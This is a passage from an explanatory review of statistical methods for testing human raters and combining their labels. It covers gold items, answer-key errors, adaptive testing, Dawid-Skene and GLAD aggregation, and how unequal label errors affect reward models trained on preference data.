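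The normal approximation is rough when accuracy is near 100%, because the scores of a rater who makes almost no mistakes don't follow a bell curve. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, warn against it for this reason and recommend acceptance sampling, an exact method from factory inspection. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, and sets limits on the risk of failing a rater at the first rate and the risk of passing a rater at the second. The developer then searches for the smallest sample, and the number of mistakes to allow in it, that keep both risks below their limits.

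Klie and colleagues use this method on batches of finished labels, but it also works for raters. An exact calculation gives about 520 gold items instead of 490 for the unskilled rater on easy items, and 22 instead of 18 for the careless rater. With 18 items and one mistake allowed, about 9% of such careless raters would pass.

Acceptance sampling is used only to decide whether a rater passes. Klie and colleagues show that it can require inspecting up to 50% fewer items than estimating the rater's error rate with the same statistical guarantees. They also say that projects usually inspect small samples and seldom justify their size.

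### What a bonus for passing detects

Liu and colleagues, who proposed tying bonuses to gold items, recommend gold items that have highly certain answers and the same format as ordinary items. The advice about certainty seems to conflict with the table, because items with certain answers are usually easy, and easy items are poor for detecting a lack of skill.

Their payment scheme explains the advice. The company pays every rater a base amount, estimates each rater's commitment from the gold items, and adds a fixed bonus if the estimate is high enough. Raters know the rule and choose how hard to work by weighing the chance of a bonus against the effort. Liu and colleagues look for the contract that makes the company's preferred level of effort the rater's best choice. The model treats low quality as a choice, so it does not account for raters who try hard and still get the answer wrong.

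Extra gold items are also less useful than ordinary statistics would suggest, because raters can adjust their effort. If raters kept their effort fixed above the pass mark, a good rater's chance of failing by bad luck would shrink exponentially as the number of gold items, n, grew. But a more precise test lets raters ease off until they are only just above the mark. Liu and colleagues prove that under the best contract, the chance of an undeserved failure falls only in proportion to 1/sqrt(n log n), so going from 25 gold items to 100 would make it about 2.4 times smaller. They suggest using a few tens to a hundred gold items.

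Whether the most certain items are best depends on how careless raters behave, and Liu and colleagues allow for two possibilities. If careless raters guess at random on some items, the most certain items expose them quickly. If they instead follow the temperature formula, carelessness hardly affects accuracy when the margin is huge. On an item that a committed rater gets right 99.99% of the time, a rater with θ = 0.6 is still right 99.6% of the time. Even a test of a hundred such items would rarely catch this rater.

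Liu and colleagues tested their advice on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person saw nine pairs of chatbot answers and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were gold, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold pairs looked like the others, while the other 45 saw the same gold pairs with an instruction such as "please select Response 2" included. The table gives accuracy on the seven ordinary pairs.

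| Type of gold | Passed both gold items | Failed at least one | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that realistic gold items are better at identifying good raters. This is plausible, because a rater can follow an obvious instruction and skim everything else, but the experiment is too small to establish it. The two gaps differ by 4 points. With 45 people in each group and seven scored pairs per person, the standard error of that difference would be about 5 points even if half of each group had failed. The experiment also doesn't show that the bonus made people work harder, since everyone could earn the same one.

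The experiment mainly detects carelessness. The researchers picked gold pairs for which a reward model assigned the answer a probability above 99.99%, and even for the ordinary pairs another model's probability was above 90%. In the running example, a careful expert would pass two easy gold items 98% of the time, a careful unskilled rater 94% and a careless expert 63%. A company that used this test would withhold bonuses from many careless raters but pay them to nearly all the careful unskilled ones.

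However, an answer can be certain without being obvious. In the example of the sisters' loan, anyone who checks the post carefully can be sure which summary names the right borrower, but a rater who skims may choose the smoother summary. Gold items like this meet both of Liu and colleagues' conditions and still test more than attention. Choosing gold items by a reward model's confidence will probably miss such items, because the reward model may also prefer the smoother summary.

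Other payment rules are designed to discourage guessing. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes one that lets raters skip items. The final payment falls for each gold item that a rater skips and rises by a multiple for each correct answer. The rule is meant to make honest effort the most profitable strategy, and skipping lets raters report that an item is too hard for them. But skipping also loses some information, since an unskilled rater's guess on a hard item is still right 60% of the time.

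### When the key is wrong

Hard gold needs a key written by people who are more accurate than the raters under test, and they are usually scarce and expensive. Even they will make mistakes on hard items. Suppose there are two possible labels and the key is wrong on a fraction e of the gold items, independently of the raters' mistakes. A rater with true accuracy p matches the key when both are right or both are wrong:

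measured accuracy = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

The term e is the same for every rater, so it cancels when we subtract one rater's score from another's. The measured gap is therefore the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. A true gap of 24 points shrinks to about 19 if the key is wrong on 10% of items, and disappears if the key is wrong on half of them.

The next table applies this to different ways of writing an answer key for hard items in the running example. The last column uses the sample-size formula with measured accuracies instead of true ones.

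| Who writes the key | Key wrong | Measured gap in points | Hard gold items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes a mistake | 0% | 24 | about 35 |
| Majority of three skilled raters | 7% | 21 | about 50 |
| One skilled rater | 16% | 16 | about 90 |
| Majority of three unskilled raters | 35% | 7 | about 520 |

Having three skilled raters label each gold item, instead of one, triples the cost of the answer key but nearly halves the number of items that each tested rater must label. This is probably worthwhile if the developer has many raters to test. An answer key made by three unskilled raters is nearly useless, because hard gold items then reveal a lack of skill as slowly as easy ones.

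If the answer key comes from the same kind of people as the raters, its mistakes won't be independent of theirs. On a misleading item, most of the crowd chooses the wrong answer, and a majority vote puts that answer in the key. An expert who answers correctly then loses a point, while raters who make the common mistake gain one. Suppose skilled raters are right on 84% of misleading items and unskilled raters on 35%. With the wrong key, the skilled raters will score 16% and the unskilled raters 65%. If about a third of the gold items were misleading in this way and the rest were ordinary hard items with a correct key, the two groups would get the same score.

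*FriendBench* gives an idea of how often a majority key could be wrong. The researchers knew from the recordings' data whether each pair of speakers had met before, so they could check the raters' answers. A key based on the majority vote of everyone who rated a conversation would have been right for 72% of the video items, each of which had at least 25 raters, and 64% of the audio items. A few conversations misled most raters in all three panels.

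Keeping only unanimous items makes the answer key more reliable but the gold set easier. *SemStyle* extended its gold set with questions on which all three annotators had agreed. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of when chatbots should apply a user's stored preferences, kept only cases with three unanimous labels. In the running example, three unskilled raters would agree on 91% of easy items but only 28% of hard ones, so an even mix of easy and hard items would become 77% easy. The unanimous answer would still be wrong on 23% of the remaining hard items.

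On misleading items, unanimity gives false confidence. If each of three raters has a 35% chance of being right, a unanimous answer will be wrong 86% of the time.

Developers can also check the answer key by reviewing gold items that many raters miss. *SemStyle* revised or removed questions that workers kept getting wrong, and let workers challenge an answer. This corrects errors in the key, but removing every commonly missed question would also discard misleading questions whose listed answers are correct, which are some of the best tests of expertise. An expert has to re-examine each disputed item to determine whether the listed answer is wrong or the question is misleading.

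More expertise would not settle some questions. Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues (2022), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, asked 40 people to judge whether a chatbot's reply was safe in each of 990 conversations. For about a quarter of the conversations, between 15 and 25 people called the reply safe and a similar number called it unsafe. Many projects would have asked only three to five people and recorded the majority answer as correct. If opinion is split 60–40, a panel of five will match the larger group's majority only 68% of the time. Testing raters against those answers would reward them for agreeing with whoever happened to be on the panel.

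### Choosing the most informative gold

Exam designers use "information" to mean how much an item reveals about a person's ability. In the Rasch model, an item's information is P × (1 − P), where P is the person's chance of answering it correctly. The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the items' total information. For the unskilled rater, an easy item has information of 0.03 and a hard one 0.24, so one hard item gives as much information as about eight easy ones. For the skilled rater, one hard item gives as much as nearly fourteen easy ones.

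In the Rasch model, an item is most informative when the rater has a 50% chance of getting it right. This is bad advice for a choice between two labels, where a 50% chance may simply mean that the rater is guessing. The other models put the best item at a higher accuracy:

| Model | Information about the rater | Rater's accuracy on the most informative item |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | P(1 − P) | 50% |
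| Three-parameter, with a guessing floor of one half | a² × ((1 − P)/P) × (2P − 1)² | 81% |
| GLAD or temperature formula | β² × P(1 − P) | 92% |

For tasks with two labels, a reasonable target is test items that raters will get right about 80 to 90% of the time. These are much harder than the "clear exemplars" that projects often choose. But an item that nobody can judge gives no information about raters' skill, however careful its answer key.

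The best items differ from rater to rater, so a developer can choose them adaptively, as some computer-based exams do. The rater starts with a gold item of medium difficulty. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the rater's ability and picks the unused gold item that gives the most information about ability at that level. It stops when the standard error of the estimate is small enough. This way, specialists soon reach items that ordinary raters could only guess at, without beginners wasting time on them.

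Adaptive testing also has drawbacks. Someone must measure the difficulty of every gold item beforehand, using many raters and a reliable key. Standard adaptive tests also count a mistake as evidence of low ability, so a careless expert will get easier items and a low skill score. Including a fixed set of very easy items alongside the adaptive ones would reveal the carelessness.

### How many gold items to use, and when

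Each gold item takes the place of an item that needs a label. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for workers who estimate quantities such as prices. In their simplest model, each estimate equals the true value plus the worker's constant bias plus random noise with variance σ². The developer measures a worker's bias from k gold items, subtracts it from the worker's other estimates, and averages the corrected estimates of r workers for each item. The expected squared error of that average is:

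error = (σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k)

Adding gold items makes the last term smaller but leaves less time for ordinary items, so r falls. If each worker answers L items, k of them gold, then r is proportional to L − k, and the error is smallest when k is close to the square root of L. A worker who answers 100 items should get about 9 gold ones, and a worker who answers 1,000 should get about 31. If workers also differ in how noisy they are, the best number of gold items for a worker who answers 100 rises to about 15. The best share of gold therefore falls as workers answer more items, which a flat 10–30% rule does not account for.

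The researchers tested the rule on students' guesses of the prices of household goods and on forecasts of American football scores. The rule predicted the best number of gold items well for football but somewhat underestimated it for prices, though using too few reduced accuracy only slightly. The students all tended to guess prices too low, an error that gold items can reveal but that comparing the students with one another would not.

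Methods that also use the ordinary items to assess raters need fewer items with known answers, if their assumptions are right. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated biased workers but analysed the data with a model that ignored bias, the best share of known-answer items for such a method rose to almost half of each worker's items.

The square-root rule is meant to minimise the error of the combined answers, not to decide whether to keep a particular rater. For a rater who labels 1,000 items, it gives almost enough gold items to detect a lack of skill if the gold items are hard. If they are easy, the rater would have to label about 240,000 items before the rule gave the 490 gold items needed.

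A developer can also use fewer gold items by running a sequential test, which updates the odds that a rater is skilled after each item and stops when those odds are high or low enough. On hard gold items in the running example, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, this would take roughly 20 items on average for the skilled rater and 16 for the unskilled one, compared with 35 in a fixed-length test.

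Bragg and colleagues built a system that also decides when to test workers again. It treats each worker as skilled or unskilled, and allows for workers who stop trying and start guessing. At each step, it gives the worker a gold item, gives them ordinary work or replaces them. In simulations, it tested new workers first, then made about one item in six a gold item, and tested more after a wrong answer.

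They tried it on three sets of real crowd answers, in which workers had to match a phrase to the right Wikipedia entry. The table shows the accuracy of the ordinary labels, with the number of labels in brackets. In the fixed test, workers answered seven gold items at the start and were allowed one mistake.

| Data set | No testing | Fixed test | Adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinWiki | 79.8% (3,857) | 87.5% (2,895) | 90.8% (2,656) |
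| Rajpal | 84.9% (8,885) | 86.8% (7,629) | 87.7% (6,867) |
| LinTag | 76.3% (3,999) | 78.4% (2,842) | 79.6% (1,253) |

Adaptive testing gave the most accurate labels on all three datasets, but fewer of them. It helped most on LinWiki, where some inaccurate workers had answered many questions. In the other two datasets, most inaccurate workers left early on their own. No method reached the 85% accuracy target on LinTag, because few workers were that accurate and testing can only select from the workers available.

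These results come from replaying old answers in a random order, so they don't show how workers would react to the tests. The system also treats all gold items as equally informative. Choosing harder gold items for workers who have already proved careful would probably save more.

### When raters recognise the gold

Gold items work only while raters can't tell them from ordinary items. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that when a project repeats a small set of gold items, raters start to notice and flag them. Raters may also share what they have found. Bragg and colleagues warn of programs that answer the identified gold items correctly and everything else at random.

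Leaks do the most damage to hard gold items. An unskilled rater who recognises half of them and is right on 60% of the rest will score 80%, and so pass a test with a 74% pass mark. Hard items are also expensive to replace, because skilled people have to write the answer key for each new one. Adaptive testing can make leaks worse if it keeps giving the same few informative items to raters of similar ability.

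Developers can reduce the problem by using a large pool of gold items that look like ordinary work and by never showing a rater the same one twice. *SemStyle* never repeated a gold item for the same rater, so the size of its gold set limited how much each rater could do. Some projects make new gold automatically by altering items with known answers, but a program that creates obvious errors will mostly produce easy gold.

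## Judging raters by their agreement, and combining their labels

Many projects collect several labels for each item, and these labels can be used to judge the raters even when nobody knows the right answers. A rater who often agrees with competent raters is probably competent too. Statistical methods use this idea to estimate raters' skill, items' difficulty and the correct labels together, with few gold items or none. These methods depend heavily on raters making mistakes independently.

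### How many unskilled votes equal one expert

The simplest way to combine labels is to take the most common one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces the case for this to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows. For three voters who are each right with probability p, the majority's accuracy is p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

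The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote among unskilled raters in the running example. The last column is for a misleading item that each rater has a 45% chance of getting right.

| Unskilled raters | Easy item | Hard item | Misleading item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 65% | 43% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 68% | 41% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 85% | 31% |

On an easy item, the majority vote of three unskilled raters is more accurate than one skilled rater, who is right 99% of the time. On a hard item, it takes 25 unskilled raters to match the skilled rater's 84% accuracy. On a misleading item, adding unskilled raters makes the result worse. For example, if most people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a larger group is more likely to choose Sydney over Canberra.

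Adding unskilled raters' votes to a skilled rater's can also make the label less accurate. On a hard item, the majority vote of one skilled and two unskilled raters is right 76% of the time, compared with 84% for the skilled rater alone. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* describes the same effect in studies of visual perception, where groups beat their best member when the members had similar ability, but not when their abilities were very unequal.

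The remedy is to give better raters more weight. If raters make mistakes independently, the best weight for a rater with accuracy p is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On a hard item, the weight is 1.66 for the skilled rater and 0.41 for an unskilled one, so the skilled rater should narrowly outvote four unskilled raters but not five. On an easy item, the weights are 4.60 and 3.48, so two unskilled raters should outvote the skilled rater.

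A single accuracy figure for each rater can therefore give the wrong answer. Over an even mix of easy and hard items, the skilled rater averages 91.5% and the unskilled rater 78.5%, which gives them weights of 2.38 and 1.29. Two unskilled raters who agree will then always outvote the skilled one, but when they both disagree with the skilled rater on a hard item, the skilled rater is right 70% of the time.

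### Finding accuracy without an answer key

To set the weights, a developer has to know how accurate the raters are, and their agreement can provide this. Suppose that three raters choose between two labels and make mistakes independently. Call 2p − 1 a rater's edge, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. For any two raters, let q be twice their rate of agreement, minus 1. Then q equals the product of their edges, so three pairs of raters give three equations for three unknown edges:

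edge of rater 1 = sqrt(q₁₂ × q₁₃ / q₂₃)

On hard items in the running example, the skilled rater agrees with each of two unskilled raters 56.8% of the time, and the unskilled raters agree with each other 52% of the time. The values of q are 0.136, 0.136 and 0.04. The skilled rater's edge is therefore 0.68, an accuracy of 84%.

This takes a lot of data when the raters are weak. Even with 2,500 shared items, the 52% agreement rate has a standard error of 1 point. The skilled rater's estimated accuracy would be 98% if the measured rate were 51%, and 78% if it were 53%. A larger crowd helps because it provides more pairs of raters to compare.

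The same agreement rates also fit a second solution, in which all three raters are wrong as often as they are right in the first. Agreement alone can't rule this out, so the method has to assume that most raters do better than chance or use some items with known answers.

### Expectation-maximisation step by step

Real projects have many raters, each of whom may label a different selection of items. Dawid and Skene handled this with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the raters:

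1. **Guess the labels.** The program starts with the majority label for each item.
2. **Score the raters and items.** It treats the guesses as a provisional answer key. Raters who match the key get high accuracy estimates. In models that include difficulty, items on which good raters disagree get high difficulty estimates.
3. **Reweight the votes.** It recalculates how probable each label is, giving more weight to the raters who scored well.
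4. **Repeat.** The new labels become the provisional key, and the program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose that raters A and B match the majority on 90% of items, while C, D and E match it on 65%. On one item, A and B choose "yes" and the other three choose "no", so the first label is "no". A and B's record gives odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1 for "yes". The other three give odds of 1.86³, or 6.4 to 1, for "no". The combined odds are about 12.6 to 1 for "yes", so the label changes to "yes". A and B now match the labels on one more item and the others on one fewer, so the next round gives A and B slightly more weight.

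The program keeps each label as a probability. An item with a 93% chance of being "yes" counts as 0.93 of a match for raters who chose "yes" and 0.07 of a match for raters who chose "no". No round makes the observed labels less probable under the model, but the process can stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

GLAD, the model that multiplies a rater's expertise α by an item's easiness β, has a simple rule for step 3:

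log-odds of "yes" = prior log-odds + β × (total α of raters who chose "yes" − total α of raters who chose "no")

The prior log-odds describe how common "yes" is before anyone votes. In step 2, the program raises a rater's α if the rater matched the probable answers more often than the current α predicts, and lowers it if less often. It adjusts each item's β in the same way.

If both labels are equally common, β changes the confidence in the result but not which label is chosen. Modelling difficulty still helps because it improves the estimates of α. A correct label on an item that everyone finds easy raises a rater's estimated α only a little.

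Whitehill and colleagues set the prior for a gold item so strongly towards its known answer that no number of votes can change it. The program then scores raters on that item against the known answer, and their new weights affect all the other items they labelled. A few gold items can be enough to rule out the mirror-image solution, but they may otherwise have little influence. If 10 of a rater's 1,000 items are gold, the program still scores the rater on the other 990 against the crowd's consensus.

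### How much these methods gain

In the simulation mentioned at the start, Whitehill and colleagues had 50 labellers each judge 1,000 images, half of them hard and half easy. Good labellers were 95% accurate on the hard images and bad labellers 54%, while both were 100% accurate on the easy ones. The table shows the average error over 20 runs.

| Method | Images labelled wrongly |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.2% |
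| Dawid and Skene's model | 8.4% |
| GLAD | 4.5% |

The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25:1, but it must be the reverse. With 48 good labellers and 2 bad ones, about 47 of the 50 would be right on a typical hard image, with a standard deviation under 2, so the majority would almost never be wrong. With 2 good labellers and 48 bad ones, only about 28 would be right, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The majority would then be wrong on about 21% of hard images, counting half of all ties as mistakes. That is 10.5% of all images, close to the reported 11.2%.

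The corrected ratio also explains why Dawid and Skene's model gained so little. The good labellers averaged 97.5% over all images and the bad ones 77%, so the model would at best give a good labeller three times the weight of a bad one. On hard images, where the votes differ, a good labeller should get about 18 times the weight. Correct weights would have cut the overall error to about 1.5%, so GLAD achieved roughly 70% of the possible improvement. But the test suited GLAD, since the simulated labellers made independent mistakes and GLAD's formula can reproduce their accuracies almost exactly.

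The gain was smaller on real labels. Whitehill and colleagues asked 20 crowd workers whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, and compared the results with labels from two certified facial-expression experts. GLAD matched the experts on 78.1% of the photographs and majority vote on 71.9%, a difference of ten photographs. Calling every smile false would have matched them on 64%. GLAD was also more accurate than majority vote on pictures of 100 computer-generated creatures whose sex was known for certain, with anything from two to eight labels per picture.

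When the researchers added thousands of random labels to the smile data, GLAD lost much less accuracy than majority vote. It also handled up to 750 added labels that were mostly the opposite of the correct answer, by assigning negative expertise to the raters who supplied them. Those raters were easy to identify because they were heavily outnumbered.

Majority vote sometimes works better than more complex methods. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which it beat both GLAD and Dawid and Skene's model when 10 to 20 fairly good raters labelled each item. When the majority is nearly always right, complex methods can add little, and estimating many rater accuracies and item difficulties introduces new errors.

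How much Dawid and Skene's model improves on majority vote also depends on the mix of raters. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre raters, and the model beat majority vote by 3.0 to 3.5 points. In another simulation, raters' accuracy depended on which answer was correct, and the advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points. Unlike a vote count, Dawid and Skene's tables can represent that dependence.

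### When raters share a mistake

Suppose the two unskilled raters in the three-rater example are still right on 60% of hard items but now use the same shortcut, such as choosing the smoother summary. They agree with each other 70% of the time instead of 52%, and nothing else changes. The formula now estimates the skilled rater's accuracy at 61% and each unskilled rater's at 82%, nearly the reverse of their true accuracies. More labels from the same three people wouldn't help, because one 61% rater and two independent 82% raters would produce the same rates of agreement.

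EM fails in the same way. The shared mistake becomes the provisional key, which penalises the expert just as a wrong gold key would, and the next round gives the expert less weight. The final labels may be worse than a majority vote, yet the model will assign them high probabilities.

*Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi, 2018) describes a set of labels on which several methods performed poorly. The researchers had six crowd workers judge whether each of 100 mammograms showed a malignant tumour. Two were wrong on less than 33% of the images, and the other four on more than 55%. The table compares existing methods with the researchers' own, ELICE, which scores workers on a few images that an expert has labelled.

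| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 55% |
| GLAD | 30% |
| GLAD with eight expert labels | 32% |
| Dawid and Skene's model | 70% |
| ELICE with eight expert labels | 71–77% |

GLAD was only about 30% accurate, so reversing all its labels would have made it about 70% accurate. It seems to have separated the two groups of workers but treated the wrong one as accurate. Dawid and Skene's method may have scored 70% partly by luck, since another version of EM in the same comparison scored 37%. Fixing eight labels barely helped GLAD, probably because the consensus on the other 92 images outweighed them.

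ELICE does better because it first scores workers on the expert's labels alone. Most versions also reverse the votes of workers who are usually wrong. Eight items are too few to measure accuracy precisely, but they are often enough to show whether a worker is above or below 50%. But the two better workers were right on more than 67% of the images, so just identifying them would have achieved much of the gain.

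Agreement between raters can sometimes identify experts without an answer key, if the wrong answers are spread across the options. Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019), in *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, studied specialist quizzes with four to six options per question, taken by 36 to 111 crowd workers. People who know the answers often agree with one another, while people who guess among five options agree only 20% of the time. The researchers' program repeatedly removes the worker who agrees least with the rest, until two are left. For each question, it accepts the answer those two share. If they differ, it brings back the removed workers, starting with the last one removed, until two people agree.

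| Quiz | Majority vote | GLAD | Best worker | Last two workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63% | 54% | 79% | 75% |
| English | 47% | 57% | 70% | 73% |
| Computing | 76% | 72% | 84% | 80% |
| Medicine | 67% | 69% | 92% | 94% |
| Pokémon | 65% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Science | 55% | 55% | 85% | 90% |

GLAD was no better than majority vote on half of the quizzes, while the new method beat both on all six. The quizzes had only 20 to 36 questions, so one question changes accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The method also relies on non-experts giving different answers from one another. With two labels and a tempting wrong answer, the last two workers could easily share the same mistake.

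Shared mistakes also limit what a large crowd can achieve. Kohli measures this by the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of raters and φ is the average correlation between their mistakes. Kohli tested nine AI models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. The models' mistakes had an average correlation (φ) of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Combining the labels with Dawid and Skene's model instead of majority vote gave 70.7%.

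People did better. Across three data sets, ten human labels were worth between four and six independent votes, which implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.17. With a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited crowd is worth only ten independent votes. In the running example, that crowd's majority would be right on about 74% of hard items, so no number of unskilled raters would match one expert.

Some methods estimate these correlations and give less weight to raters who tend to vote alike. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly they vote alike. When six AI judges decided whether a passage answered a question, this method was 90% accurate, compared with 82% for a weighted vote and 80% for a simple majority. Human crowds are harder to model this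 way, because six judges form only 15 pairs but 200 crowd workers form 19,900, and most of those pairs may have labeled few of the same items.

### Severe and lenient raters

Some projects ask raters to score answers instead of choosing between them, and then raters can differ in severity as well as skill. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, correct for this with an extension of the Rasch model:

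log-odds of score k rather than k − 1 = quality − strictness of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for score k

Raising a rater's severity by 1 divides the odds of each higher score by about 2.7, whatever the quality of the answer. The thresholds vary from rater to rater, which allows for raters who avoid the ends of the scale. For the model to work, raters must score some of the same answers, because otherwise a rater's low scores could mean either that the rater is harsh or that the answers are bad.

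They applied the model to 6,312 ratings from OpenAI's summarisation project. Fifteen raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The sources of the summaries included 17 AI systems and human writers. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale much more than the others.

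The model T5 ranked highest among the AI systems in the raw scores. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. Rater 10 had scored the model that now ranked first, which may have lowered that model's raw average.

The new ranking is weak evidence about the systems, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their work as a proof of concept. They fitted the model separately to each system's summaries because fitting all the systems together did not produce stable estimates. The zero point may differ between fits, so the scores may not be comparable between systems.

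Correcting for severity also doesn't correct for differences in skill. A harsh rater may still put every summary in the right order, while a rater of average severity may score them at random. In a preference comparison, severity cancels out because a harsh rater marks down both answers.

### Estimating rater quality from comparisons

The same alternating approach works for preference comparisons. The program estimates a score for each answer, checks how well each rater's choices fit those scores, and re-estimates the scores with more weight on the raters whose choices fit well. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* names Crowd-BT, a 2013 extension of the Bradley-Terry model, as its closest predecessor. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains that in models of this kind, a rater with very low estimated precision contributes almost random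 comparisons, which therefore count for little.

*am-ELO* (2025) applies the idea to public contests between chatbots and flags raters whose estimated ability is negative, meaning that they tend to choose the model with the lower score. A flagged rater may be careless, but if most raters prefer answers that read smoothly, the flagged rater could be the one who checks the facts.

*Users as Annotators* extends this to ordinary chatbot users, who sometimes see two answers to their own question and pick one. They may know the subject better than a hired rater, but they have no particular reason to choose carefully. The company can't slip in gold items either, because the users write the questions. The paper's solution is to take the two answers from models of different strength. Careful users should then prefer the stronger model more often than careless ones do:

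P(user picks the stronger model) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

This is the coin-toss formula from earlier, with the user's attentiveness η in place of θ and μ in place of p. Here μ is the rate at which a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model. If μ is 74%, a user with η = 0.2 will pick the stronger model only 55% of the time. An EM program estimates how attentiveness varies across users and then how attentive each one is, without using the questions or the answers.

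The choices alone can't determine both numbers. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive with μ at 60%, or have η = 0.2 with μ at 100%. The researchers therefore assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons labelled by experts. These comparisons serve the same purpose as gold items, but users never see them.

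They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 choices each. The attentive choices came from a reward model and the rest from coin tosses. They then trained a language model on the choices, with and without the fifth of users who seemed least attentive. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original model. For the last column, they selected users by their true attentiveness, which a real company would not know.

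| μ | All users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when one model was clearly stronger, but had no effect when the two were equally good, because attentive and careless users then made the same choices on average. In the main tests, which used two sets of questions and two mixes of users, the gain ranged from 1 to 6 points.

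The simulated users differed only in attentiveness, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can handle differences in skill. A careful user who can't tell which of two difficult answers is right will also pick the stronger model only about half the time, and the filter will classify that user as careless. It will also classify an expert as careless if the weaker model happens to answer that expert's questions just as well.

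## What unequal label errors do to a reward model

Some wrong labels will reach the reward model no matter how carefully a developer tests raters and weights their labels. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and which pairs they fall on.

### What a reward model learns from one hard pair

Suppose answer A is truly better than answer B, many raters compare the two, and a share p of them choose A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average training penalty is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing A equals p. Solving the formula for the difference between the scores gives A's lead:

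lead of A = ln(p / (1 − p))

The table applies this to a hard pair in the running example.

| Who labels the pair | Share choosing A | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled raters | 84% | 1.66 |
| Unskilled raters | 60% | 0.41 |
| One skilled and four unskilled raters | 64.8% | 0.61 |
| Unskilled raters, if the pair misleads them | 45% | −0.20 |

Unskilled raters still put A ahead, but by only a quarter as much. Adding one expert to four unskilled raters helps little, because the standard formula weights every label equally. On the misleading pair, the reward model learns to score B higher, and more labels from the same kind of people would only make it learn the wrong order more precisely.

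This calculation treats the pair in isolation. A real reward model computes scores from the text of the answers, so labels on similar pairs also affect the result. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted about as wide a lead when raters were split as when they agreed, even when training included every rater's label separately. A 60–40 split therefore doesn't guarantee a small lead. One possible reason is that the winning answer had a feature, such as greater length, that usually wins other comparisons.

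### Evenly spread errors and errors on hard pairs

In an even mix of easy and hard pairs, unskilled raters get 21.5% of labels wrong and skilled raters 8.5%. Flipping 15.7% of the skilled raters' labels at random would also raise their error rate to 21.5%, but it would affect the reward model's scores very differently than the unskilled raters' errors do.

| Labels | Wrong overall | Lead on an easy pair | Lead on a hard pair |
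|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled raters | 8.5% | 4.60 | 1.66 |
| Unskilled raters | 21.5% | 3.48 | 0.41 |
| Skilled raters, 15.7% flipped at random | 21.5% | 1.63 | 1.01 |

Random flips shrink the larger lead, the one on the easy pair, the most. Unskilled raters' errors instead remove a quarter of the lead on the easy pair and three-quarters of the lead on the hard one. The easy lead is 2.8 times the hard lead with skilled labels and 8.6 times with unskilled labels, so a reward model trained on unskilled labels gives much less relative weight to qualities that take skill to notice.

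Random flips can't reverse the order of two answers if they affect fewer than half of the labels. If a share p of labels favors answer A and a share e of all labels then flips at random, the share favoring A becomes e + (1 − 2e) × p, as in the formula for a faulty answer key. This stays above one half whenever p does. Errors that depend on the pair can reverse the order even when the overall error rate is low, because most raters can still be wrong about one kind of pair.

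Ranking answers in the right order may not be enough either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tested a reward model that ranked every answer correctly but gave most of them similar scores. Language models trained with it did worse than those trained with less accurate reward models, even though the researchers had put all the rewards on the same scale. Similar scores give reinforcement learning only a weak training signal.

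### Why hard pairs become more common

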